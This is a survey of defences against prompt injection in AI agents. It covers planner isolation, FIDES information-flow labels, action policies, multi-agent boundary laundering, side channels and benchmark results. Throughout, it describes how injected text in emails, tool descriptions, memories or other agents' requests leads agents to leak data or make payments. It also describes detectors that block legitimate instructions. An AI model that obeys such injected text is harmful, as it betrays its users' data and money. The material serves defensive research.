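CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they aren't well suited to expressing rules about a whole task. CaMeLoT can require, for instance, that a security agent confirm an alert before it cuts a computer off from the network, or that it eventually close every ticket it opens. CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe program because it assumes a loop could repeat any number of times, including numbers that would never occur in practice.

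### Letting the planner read untrusted text at a price

A planner can't always work out the whole task in advance. If the user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the planner needs the list's contents before it can choose the tools. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planner read untrusted text but then restricts what the agent can do.

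FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and a combination of the two is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the permitted readers, and a combination keeps only the readers common to all its parts. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, then only Ben and Cara may read a text based on both:

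{Ann, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dan} = {Ben, Cara}

The planner's conversation has labels too, and its integrity label starts as trusted. When a tool returns a result, FIDES checks whether adding it would make the conversation less trusted or more confidential. If not, the planner reads the result directly. Otherwise, FIDES stores the result in a variable. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have the quarantined model answer a question about it. The planner can also read the contents itself, in which case FIDES applies the variable's labels to the whole conversation from then on.

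Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. One allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it and all its arguments are trusted. The other allows the agent to send information only to people who are permitted to read it. An operator can also set conditions for each argument. For example, a messaging tool might require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the body, so the agent can send a colleague a summary of a web page.

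Suppose the planner opens the plumber's email, and an injection in it takes full control of the planner and makes it request a call to forward all the mail. FIDES has already marked the conversation as untrusted, so the first policy blocks the call. The agent has lost isolation, because untrusted text can influence which calls the planner requests, but the policy prevents that influence from causing any consequential action. Narisetty and colleagues compare this to Biba's integrity model, an established computer security rule under which a program that reads untrusted data loses the authority to change trusted data.

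*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's plan can't depend on results that arrive while the agent is working, whereas the FIDES planner can open a variable and change its plan. If the user asked for a series of payments from a to-do list that arrived by email, the FIDES planner could read the list and work out which payments to make, but the policy would block them unless a person approved them.

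FIDES also labels each of the quarantined model's answers with its type, which limits how much information the answer can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a choice from eight options carries at most three bits. Free text has no such limit. The software enforces the type by restricting which tokens the model can generate. A policy can then let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email influence a consequential action, but block free-text answers from doing so. One bit is too little to hold a new instruction, but an attacker who manipulates the answer could still cause harm if the question is whether to make a payment.

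With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. When Costa and colleagues turned off the policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against all the planners they tested, including FIDES. Hiding text in variables is therefore not enough if the planner can read those variables and then act without policy checks.

### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

An agent that does only a few kinds of task may not need a special interpreter or a full system of labels. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns for such agents, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

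| Pattern | How it works | What it forbids | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model matches a request to a fixed list of actions | Results never return to the model | Nothing through those results |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading any results | Results can't add or replace a call | Change values in the planned calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, which a further step combines with the others | The models that read documents can't take harmful actions or pass on free text | Falsify the answer about its own document |
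| Dual model | The planner handles untrusted text only through variables | The planner can't read the text, and the quarantined model can't call tools | Change what a variable contains |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | The data can't change the program | Change values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's message once the agent has turned it into an action | The message can't influence the later reply | Influence the action itself |

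The action selector is the most restrictive design. A customer-service agent built this way might only be able to send customers a link to their last order or direct them to the right settings page. It never reads what those actions return, so an injection in the results can't affect it.

When a user asks a plan-then-execute assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the assistant first commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to an address it already has. An injection in a calendar entry could rewrite the body of the email but not change the recipient or add a second email. CaMeL uses code then execute, which extends this idea from a list of calls to a full program.

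Map-reduce suits tasks with many documents. Suppose a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices among their files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Another model then writes the email and attaches the files that received a "yes". An attacker can get a malicious file attached, but could do the same with a fake invoice. The malicious file can't make the agent send other files.

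Context minimisation protects against prompt injection by the user, whereas the other patterns all rely on the user being honest. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and include text meant to make it offer a large discount. The model turns the message into a database query for current offers, and the system deletes the message before the model writes its reply.

These patterns protect an agent by limiting the tasks it can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. For an email and calendar assistant, they consider plan then execute, the dual-model pattern and code then execute. For a software engineering agent, which must read a lot of outside code and documentation, they apply only the dual-model pattern.

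### What the guarantee assumes

Kolluri and colleagues state that information-flow control, the data-labelling method that FIDES uses, rules out prompt injection if the labels and policies are correct. The software can work out labels for new data from the old, but someone has to decide how to label data when it first enters the system. A shared calendar is hard to label because the user owns it but anyone who sends an invitation may be able to write in it. If a developer labels the whole calendar as trusted, an attacker can reach the planner by sending an invitation. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

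The planner also reads descriptions of its tools, which f-secure and FIDES both assume are trusted. That is reasonable if the operator wrote them. But if users can install third-party applications, an attacker can publish one with an injection in its description. Li and colleagues designed their system, ACE, for this case. Its planner writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone before the system matches each step to an installed application. A malicious description might influence which application carries out a step, but it can't add steps to the plan.

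The policy must also be correct. If an operator forgets that a calendar tool can email invitations to outsiders, and so doesn't list it as a tool that sends information out, the interpreter will let private data leave even though it enforces the policy exactly as written. Isolation limits the agent to the calls in the plan whatever the policy contains, but the policy determines which values those calls may use.

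Isolation also depends on the user's request being trustworthy, because the planner would treat any hostile text pasted into that request as the user's own words.

The same problem arises when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the first to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The first agent had the second fetch the data from a database, where the researchers had planted an injection. The first agent then put a summary of the data into its request to the third, which sends messages. CaMeL had kept the injected text away from the first two agents' planners, but the third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its planner read the injection and added an email sending the applicants' details to an outsider.

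This failure was rare across their wider benchmark. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL running on each agent separately. The rate fell to 0.0% when Peters-Gill and colleagues had the agents exchange instructions and data through separate channels, so that a planner never read text that another agent took from an untrusted source.

Finally, the guarantee covers only the channels that the software monitors. The last step of the invoice plan shows a message to the user, and an image in that message can leak private data if the user's device fetches it from an address that contains the data. Willison therefore recommends that an assistant show links and images only from approved addresses. The proof for FIDES covers information that passes directly from one value to another, but not what an observer could infer from the order or timing of the agent's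 tool calls.

Garby and colleagues found a leak of this indirect kind in CaMeL. In a simplified version, a program sets a flag to "rich", and a later line changes the flag only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, that line never runs, so the interpreter never marks the flag as depending on the balance. The program can then send an email that depends on the flag, which reveals that the user is rich. CaMeL's planner writes the program from trusted text, so an injected email could not insert these lines. The leak would matter if the planner wrote such a program for an innocent reason, or if hostile text got into the user's request.

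Garby and colleagues say that CaMeL has no general proof of security, and that the proof for FIDES applies to one fixed form of agent loop. They wrote a computer-checked proof for their own programming language that covers every program, including agents that write and run code. The proof still allows a program to reveal a little information through whether it finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in the language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

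## What isolation does not protect

An isolated agent takes only the actions that its planner chose based on trusted text. An attacker may still be able to supply the values used in those actions, or mislead the person who reads the agent's output. The guarantee itself fails if the software treats an attacker's text as the user's, or if the policy is wrong.

### Altered values

Suppose the newest email from the plumber is a forgery that asks for payment to the attacker's account. The quarantined model correctly extracts the account number from the email, the controller puts it into the planned payment, and the bank sends the money to the attacker. Every part of the system has worked as designed. *SPA* (2026) points out that the attacker needed no malicious instruction.

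Isolation may make the forgery harder to notice. An ordinary agent reads the email before it pays, so it might see that the account number differs from the one on last month's invoice. An isolated planner writes the payment step before the agent opens the mailbox, and it never reads the number. Peters-Gill and colleagues observed a harmless version of this problem on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. When one agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for similar ones. The agent that had asked could then carry on with the wrong data because its plan was already fixed.

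An action policy that allows payments only to the user's saved payees would stop the forged invoice, but how the operator writes the policy matters. If the software only checks that the account number in the email is on the saved list, a dishonest former contractor who is still on the list could forge the plumber's invoice and get paid. It is safer to require that the number come from the list itself. The planner then has to look up the plumber's account under the name the user typed, and the email has no influence on who receives the money. The email still supplies the amount, so the operator may want to limit that too.

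Under this policy, the agent can't take an account number from the email, so the user has to enter it by hand for any new plumber and for any existing one who has changed banks. Similar rules for other tools have similar drawbacks. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of checking that a recipient's address belongs to a trusted domain before the agent sends an email. This check would prevent the agent from writing to a new client.

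How strict a policy can be depends on how much the user has specified. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides user requests into those that specify an action and all its values, those that specify the action but leave values to be read from content, and those that leave even the action to the content. "Pay the invoice in the plumber's email" is of the second kind, and "do whatever this email asks" is of the third. Attacks succeeded far more often on requests of the third kind. Ma and colleagues add that people typically give agents the less precise kinds, since they use agents to avoid spelling everything out.

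Even a sensible policy can fail if the software compares values carelessly. The same address, file path or number can often be written in several ways, and a check may recognise only one of them. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested four sets of checks on 33 harmful tool calls, many of which disguised their arguments in this way:

| Check on each tool call | Harmful calls let through |
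|---|---|
| Is the tool on an approved list? | 27 of 33 |
| Simple checks on the arguments | 18 of 33 |
| Stricter checks on the arguments | 6 of 33 |
| Does the call fit this particular task, and may this data leave? | 1 of 33 |

The simple and stricter checks performed equally well against simulated attackers who did not vary their arguments. When the attackers could vary them over 25 attempts, they beat the simple checks 84.6% of the time and the stricter ones 30.8% of the time. An operator who tested only with fixed attacks would have missed this difference.

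An attacker can also use a value to choose which branch of the plan the agent follows. If the agent pays invoices under £500 automatically and asks the user about larger ones, a forger will presumably ask for £499 to avoid the check. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, a term from earlier work on agents that operate a computer through its screen.

The software could instead ask the user to approve every payment to a new account. Narisetty and colleagues warn that this gives the attacker a person to deceive, and that people who have to approve many requests stop reading them carefully. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful requests and never tires. With no other checks in place, a model fully under an attacker's control still got a severe action approved in 92.6% of cases, because it could keep asking. That is close to what 25 independent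 requests would give:

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%

The reviewer's 90% is an assumption, but the arithmetic shows why approval works better when the planner is isolated. The attacker can't add payments to the plan, so one forged invoice leads to one approval request, which the user has a fair chance of reading properly.

### Misleading text

Many tasks end with text for a person to read, and isolation does not stop an injection from changing that text. If an isolated agent summarised a phishing email like those that Barracuda found, the email's hidden instructions could put a false notice about payment details into the summary. The agent's plan would be to fetch the email, have the quarantined model summarise it and show the result to the user. The quarantined model has to read the hidden instructions to summarise the email, and if it follows them, the controller will show the user the altered summary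 without departing from the plan.

CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this harm from what the system is meant to prevent, as Narisetty and colleagues note. They expect the problem to grow as people act on more text written by agents.

Actions that the policy permits can still carry misleading text. When Aljumaily and colleagues ran their strictest checks against a simulated model under an attacker's full control, the attacks that still succeeded were of this kind, and they occurred in 23.1% of episodes. Examples include a false statement in a report the agent was supposed to write and a link to a fraudulent website in an email it was supposed to send. More checks on the tool call's arguments would not help, because the tool and the recipient are correct and only the meaning of the text is wrong.

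Aljumaily and colleagues rate the average harm of these attacks at 0.69 out of 10, but they gave each tool a fixed severity, so writing a false report counts as 3 out of 10 whatever the report says. A false report that led an accounts department to change a supplier's bank details could do far more damage. They suggest that operators who consider such content more serious use stricter review.

Another test of the checks used two small open models and a fixed set of attacks. The models requested the attacker's tool call in 64% and 84% of episodes, and the strictest checks let an attack through in 1.3% and 7.7%. These checks are an action policy without isolation, because the model that chose the actions had read the injections.

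A summary needs free text, so an operator can't restrict the quarantined model to short, fixed answers. For tasks like this, the accuracy of the output depends on how well the quarantined model itself resists injections, which is what model-level defences try to improve.

### Leaks through which steps run

Labels on data can stop an agent from sending private information to an outsider, but the outsider may still learn something by seeing whether the agent acts. Suppose a plan checks the user's bank balance and visits a supplier's website only if the user can afford an order. The request contains nothing private, but anyone who knows the plan and can see the website's log learns whether the balance was high enough.

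Each such observation reveals at most one bit, so 14 of them could distinguish 2¹⁴ (16,384) values, enough to identify a four-digit PIN. An injected email can't write such tests into the plan, so side channels are a smaller risk than altered values for most agents, though an operator with very sensitive data might rank the two differently.

CaMeL's developers looked for these leaks in their own system. *PolicySniff* (2026) summarises three they describe: outside requests that depend on private data, errors that change what the agent visibly does next, and the timing of actions when a program can read a clock. Narisetty and colleagues report that the developers demonstrated the first two and concluded that CaMeL is vulnerable to side channels. An error can leak information because it may stop every later step, so someone who doesn't receive an email they expected from the agent learns that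 something went wrong earlier.

CaMeL's strict mode addresses the first two leaks as its developers presented them. Inside a conditional branch, the interpreter labels results as depending on the condition, even if no private value was copied into them. To address the third leak, the interpreter gives programs no access to a clock. Some gaps remain, including the leak through branches that never run. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, Garby and colleagues also criticised the way CaMeL retries a failed program. Whether a program fails a policy check can depend on private data, so repeated failures and retries may reveal more of it.

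A refusal can be informative for the same reason. *Causality Laundering* (2026) considers an attacker who exploits an agent's ability to observe when the software denies a tool call. The call never runs, but the denial may change what the agent does later. *PolicySniff* studies a leak that no check on tool calls could catch. An observer runs a program on the same graphics processor as the agent's model, measures that program's own work, and uses the measurements to infer which policy the model is working under.

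### Text with the wrong label

Suppose a user copies the plumber's entire email into the chat and types "deal with this". The harness receives one message from the user and labels all of it as trusted, so the planner treats the attacker's words as part of the request. The same email would have been harmless if the agent had fetched it from the mailbox.

Software can identify where text came from only if it handled the text at every step, and it usually has no record of where the text on a user's clipboard came from. An interface could label all pasted text as untrusted, but the label would also apply to the user's own notes and to a colleague's instructions that the user wants the agent to follow.

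A wrong label can outlast the task that produced it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT in which attacker-controlled text entered trusted storage through the Memories feature, which keeps information between conversations. If an isolated agent treated its stored memories as trusted, its planner could read an injection during an unrelated task, weeks after the agent first processed it. To prevent this, the software would have to save each memory with its provenance label and restore the label when the agent retrieves the memory.

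Narisetty and colleagues think real deployments will fail at assigning the first label to a piece of data, a step that none of the systems they surveyed specifies in enough detail. In a benchmark, everything a tool returns comes from one known source, but a company's support ticket might contain a customer's complaint, an employee's reply and a quoted email from a supplier, all in one database field.

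### Policies written by a model

Enforcing a policy does not prevent unsafe actions that the policy permits, as *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) acknowledges. Rules that are sensible on their own can also be unsafe together. For example, if one rule lets an agent copy private notes into a team folder and another lets it share that folder with a client, the agent can expose the notes to the client. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for agents, lists unsafe combinations of rules among CaMeL's remaining weaknesses.

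Some systems, such as Progent, have a language model write the policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that nobody can guarantee the model will grant only the access a task needs. Engineers can in principle check an ordinary security component against a precise specification, but a model that predicts policies has none.

If the model writes the policy from the user's request alone, an attacker can't influence the policy, though the model may still misjudge what the user wants. The risk increases when the model can widen the policy during the task, because it may base that decision on something an attacker wrote. Widening is hard to avoid when the user asks the agent to work through an emailed to-do list, since the policy has to allow actions the user never named. Progent's solver can detect that a change would permit new tool calls, but it can't determine whether the user would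 want them.

Some systems learn policies from experience, which gives attackers another way to influence them. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a system that derives new rules from harmful episodes. Five direct attacks failed, including attempts to plant instructions in the stored rules and to crowd out an existing rule with extra memories. An indirect attack worked. The attacker caused an episode that really was harmful, and the system correctly learned from it, but the resulting rule was too broad. Such a rule would presumably block legitimate work, so the attacker could make the agent less useful without taking control of it.

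### Several agents working together

Companies increasingly divide work between agents, one of which takes the user's request and passes parts of it to the others. In the job applicant example, CaMeL protected every agent, but an injection still reached the messaging agent's planner. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text loses its untrusted status when it passes from one agent to another.

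They also proved that this problem affects every system of this type that has at least two agents and one untrusted source, although the proof doesn't cover how often it will happen. The proof assumes that an agent can use one tool's result in a call to another tool or agent, and that it can return a tool's result to whoever asked for it. If an agent that can read untrusted text can also call a second agent, some user request will lead it to put that text into its instructions to the second agent. If another agent called it instead, it can return the text to that agent, which can then call it again with the text in its new instructions. In both cases, a planner treats the attacker's words as a request from its user.

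Their benchmark extends AgentDojo to several agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models. With CaMeL on each agent separately, about nine of the 4,745 attacks succeeded, all by boundary laundering and all on two models:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
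| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Multi-CaMeL is the remedy that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose. Each request from one agent to another has two parts, a message and a set of named variables. If the plumber's invoice went to a separate payments agent, the request might be:

```
payments_agent(
    message = "Pay the supplied amount to the supplied account",
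    variables = {account: VAR2, amount: VAR3}
)
```

The payments agent's planner reads only the message, and its program fetches the variables when it runs. The interpreter enforces this separation by rejecting any message that depends on a tool's output, so the first agent can't put the email's text into the message by mistake. The variables keep their provenance labels, so an action policy on the payments agent can take into account that the account number came from an email.

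Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without action policies. The results therefore show that the attacks could not add steps to a plan, but provide little evidence about altered values. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's score without CaMeL as evidence of immunity. Multi-CaMeL uses CaMeL's interpreter, so it inherits the gaps that Garby and colleagues found in the interpreter's dependency tracking. In some cases, a message could depend on a tool's output without the interpreter detecting it. The design so far covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each takes requests from a single other agent. Agents that share a memory or message one another freely would need further rules.

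### A gate on commands

Coding agents often work through a shell, where one tool can do almost anything. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, built a benchmark of 40 such tasks, including debugging and deploying software, with injections hidden in places such as files, file names and terminal output. In one experiment they compared an undefended agent with two defences that check each command before it runs. The first is based on CaMeL and the second on Progent. Each figure below is the attack success rate over about 200 pairs of an attack and a task:

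| Model | Undefended | CaMeL-style gate | Progent adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

With the CaMeL-style gate, changes ranged from a fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 4.2, all within the margin of error. The only clear change in the table is the rise for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the Progent adaptation. This model's undefended rate may be an underestimate, because many of its runs in the main benchmark reached a spending limit before they finished.

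Nguyen and colleagues also tested Meta-SecAlign, the trained defence, on a larger set of 400 pairs. It reduced attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on a 70-billion-parameter one. It was the only defence in this part of the study that measurably helped.

The gate did not isolate anything, so this is not evidence against isolation. Nguyen and colleagues thought adapting the full CaMeL to a shell was too large a job, so they kept the ordinary loop and added software that checks commands against a policy derived from the user's request. The model that chose the commands still read every injection. They say their conclusions apply to these adaptations, not to every version of CaMeL or Progent.

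The attacks were also hard for a gate to recognise. One was meant to lower a version number in a project file, and another to turn on debugging in a configuration file. An agent fixing a project needs permission to edit files like these, so a policy based only on the type of command would probably allow both.

Nguyen and colleagues' method of counting successful attacks may also have put the gates at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini read a record of each run and judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. The matching instructions for human annotators counted an unsuccessful attempt to obey the injection as compliance. Blocking a harmful command might therefore not be counted as a success for the gate, because the agent had still decided to run the command. A trained defence acts on that decision directly. In a checked sample, GPT-4o-mini also missed 24 of the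 60 runs that people had labelled as compromised.

The experiment is still a useful warning for anyone who wants to add an action policy to an existing coding agent. If the agent has one general-purpose tool and its model has read the injection, the policy may be able to safely forbid very little. Progent's adaptation reduced the share of tasks completed by between 64% and 75% on three of the four models for which Nguyen and colleagues recorded it, with no clear gain in security.

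*EvoSafeHarness* (2026) reports a similar contrast between benchmarks. With CaMeL, the average attack success rate was zero on AgentDojo, but on Agent-SafetyBench, which covers unsafe behaviour more broadly, it fell only from 17.2% to 15.9%. Keeping untrusted text away from the planner does not help if the planner chooses a harmful action because the user asked for one or because it misunderstood the task.

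### Tests with adaptive attackers

Trained defences looked strong until attackers adapted to them. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested whether Progent, a defence outside the model, would fail in the same way. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write Progent's policies. They ran eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments against every injection task, and repeated the whole test three times.

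Their adaptive attack targeted the part of Progent that relies on a model. Besides telling the agent to do something harmful, the injection presented the action as a routine step that the user had already approved, in the hope that the policy model would widen the rules to allow it. The averages were:

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
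| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Utility under attack, mean | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think its gentler wording probably made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions, and that this outweighed any gain from misleading the policy model. If so, the low figure partly reflects a weak attack. The workspace results also lower the averages, because the small model followed none of the injections there, even without a defence. In banking and Slack alone, the standard attack succeeded about 39% of the time with no defence and 6% with Progent, while the adaptive attack succeeded about 4% of the time against Progent.

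Progent reduced utility by about 18 points in this test, with the entire drop in Slack and workspace tasks. The defended agent also made about 15 times as many model calls per task, because the policy model ran again after each tool call.

The study is also small, covering one 7-billion-parameter model and one attack template, and has not been peer reviewed. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds agent security tools on the same principle as Progent, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They say the study does not show that such defences resist adaptive attackers. They did not test an attack that uses only tool calls the policy already allows. This may be the most promising approach for an attacker, since it doesn't require the policy model to make a mistake.

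Ma and colleagues tested Progent with a more capable attacker in the same month. In AutoDojo, a language model analyses why some injections in a ranked list of past attempts did better than others, then writes a new one. It is given only each injection's success rate, and isn't told which defence is in use. On GPT-4o-mini, five defences had kept the success rate of static attacks close to zero. The adaptive attacker raised it against four of them, in one case from zero to 28.0%, but not against Progent. This supports the result of Narisetty and colleagues with a different model and a better attack. But the attacker had a small budget and did not know Progent's rules, so someone who had studied them might do better.

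Both tests concern an action policy, which leaves the planner exposed to the attacker's text. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested a design closer to isolation. Software outside the model decides what the agent may do, and a proof shows that untrusted text can't affect that decision. The attackers had up to ten attempts in each of 30 scenarios, and some had full knowledge of the system. None of their 12 attempts to authorise an action succeeded. The attacks that did succeed changed the text the model produced, for example by getting it to write a translation or a haiku.

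Twelve failed attempts are weak evidence by themselves, because they are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%. The claim that no email can authorise an action rests on the proof, which holds only if the software matches the design and labels its inputs correctly. Attackers will presumably look for a mislabelled input or send a convincing fake invoice.

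## What isolation costs in capability and ease of use

A planner that can't read results can't change its plan in response to them. Suppose the user asks an agent to pay the plumber, and the bank replies that it has emailed the user a code to enter first. An ordinary agent reads the reply, finds the code in the user's email and enters it. An isolated planner never sees the reply, so even without an attack, the payment fails unless the original plan included a step for this case.

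### Four kinds of task

How often this happens depends on what the agent needs from the text it reads:

| What the agent needs from untrusted text | Example | What isolation permits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the user has specified every action and value | "Pay £200 to the plumber in my saved payees" | The whole task |
| Material for an answer | "Summarise the plumber's email" | The whole task, though an injection can distort the summary |
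| Values for actions already chosen | "Pay the invoice in the plumber's email" | The payment, if the action policy accepts an account number from an email |
| The choice of the next action | "Do whatever the plumber's email asks" | Only actions that the planner foresaw and wrote into the plan |

In the last example, the plumber might want a deposit, a photograph of the boiler or a different appointment. The planner could write a branch for each of these and have the quarantined model choose among them, but the plan won't cover a request the planner didn't predict. FIDES can make a new plan after reading the email, but a person then has to approve any consequential action.

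Some tasks are hard to classify before the agent begins. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to answer an email and attach a particular file stored online. The agent may have to search for the file and look through several similar ones. A capable planner might include those steps from the start, while a weaker one might leave them out and fail.

### CaMeL on AgentDojo

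CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues cite these figures as results for OpenAI's o3 model under attack. They also report that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, which makes each task nearly three times as expensive to run.

Two other groups measured larger losses with other models. One is the ToolFence group, and the other is Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*. Their figures here are for tasks without attacks:

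| Model | Utility, no defence | Utility with CaMeL | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 84% | 77% | CaMeL's developers |
| Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 43.1% | ToolFence's developers |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 37.1% | ToolFence's developers |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.6% | about 38% | DRIFT's developers |

Each group was promoting its own defence and may have put less effort into getting good results from CaMeL. But the choice of model probably matters too. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. Failing all six would lower the score by about 6 points, so most of a 23-point loss must have other causes. Presumably the weaker planners wrote faulty programs or left out steps that a better planner would have included.

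CaMeL can also be slow. The ToolFence paper reports that CaMeL averaged 81.7 seconds per case on 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max, compared with 6.3 seconds for the undefended agent. The paper attributes the delay to CaMeL's repeated model calls as it writes and runs its program.

### Tasks that need a new plan

Few AgentDojo tasks need replanning, so the benchmark does little to measure the main drawback of isolation. Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to measure this drawback. Its 60 tasks cover online shopping, GitHub (a site where programmers share code) and daily life. They average 7.1 steps, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and every one requires the agent to revise its plan.

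Every task also includes at least one genuine instruction in a tool result that the agent has to follow. For example, a shop's checkout page tells the agent to verify the account with a one-time code from the user's inbox. GitHub rejects an upload and tells the agent to download other people's changes first. A colleague's email asks for a meeting summary to be shared and a new event added to the calendar. An agent with a defence that ignores every instruction in tool results would fail all of these tasks.

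Pairing the tasks with 28 injection tasks gives 560 security cases. The injections appear where an outsider could plausibly have put them, such as in a web page's advertising banner. The results below are for GPT-4o, except that Meta-SecAlign is a trained version of Llama 3.3 70B:

| Defence | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
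| Prompt sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI (detector) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (detector) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

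CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any model, because it fixed its program before reading the instructions the tasks depended on. The tool filter failed for a similar reason. It selects the agent's tools at the start, and removed some that the agent later needed.

DRIFT's developers also report that CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks. Their report doesn't independently confirm the result, because DRIFT is a rival defence and three of its developers also worked on AgentDyn. However, the same three helped build PIGuard, which did very badly on AgentDyn, so the benchmark doesn't simply favour their own work.

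CaMeL also scored zero partly because Li and colleagues left out every task that an agent could plan in advance, so the result doesn't measure how often people give agents open-ended work. CaMeL might be able to complete some of the tasks with a better plan. For example, the plan could include a branch for the one-time codes that shops often send, but not for a colleague's unpredictable list of requests.

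Among the other defences, ProtectAI and PIGuard misclassified genuine instructions as injections. Prompt Guard 2 let most tasks through when there was no attack, but when it detected an injection it discarded the whole tool result, including information the agent needed. Progent, which keeps most of its utility on AgentDojo, lost most of it here because its policy model performed poorly at choosing permissions from a larger set of tools.

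Meta-SecAlign has the best balance in the table, but the table covers only a fixed attack. The adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 96% of cases. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against recent models. With no defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the tasks, and the standard attack succeeded against it only 0.9% of the time. An attack Li and colleagues adapted by hand to the scenarios raised this to 3.0%.

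### Letting the agent leave the plan

DRIFT tries to recover the lost utility by letting the agent depart from its plan. A model first uses only the user's request to write the expected sequence of tool calls and a checklist for their arguments. The agent then works as usual and reads what its tools return. DRIFT allows a call outside the plan if the tool only reads data. If the tool would change something or contact someone, another model checks whether the call fits the user's request. DRIFT also uses a model to find instructions in tool results that conflict with the request, and removes them before the agent reads the results.

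DRIFT's developers added these parts one at a time to an agent using GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo:

| Version | Utility, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Fixed plan, with review of departures | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| As above, with conflicting instructions removed | 57.3% | 1.4% |

The fixed plan lowered utility by 20 points, and reviewing departures from it recovered 15 of those points. The fixed plan did about as well as the flexible one on tasks of one or two steps, but much worse on longer tasks.

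DRIFT gives up the guarantee that strict isolation provides, because its agent reads untrusted text and its protection depends on models that an attacker may be able to mislead. In DRIFT's tests, two adaptive attacks on the model that looks for conflicting instructions raised the attack success rate to only about 2%. However, detectors have often had similarly low rates until stronger attackers tried them.

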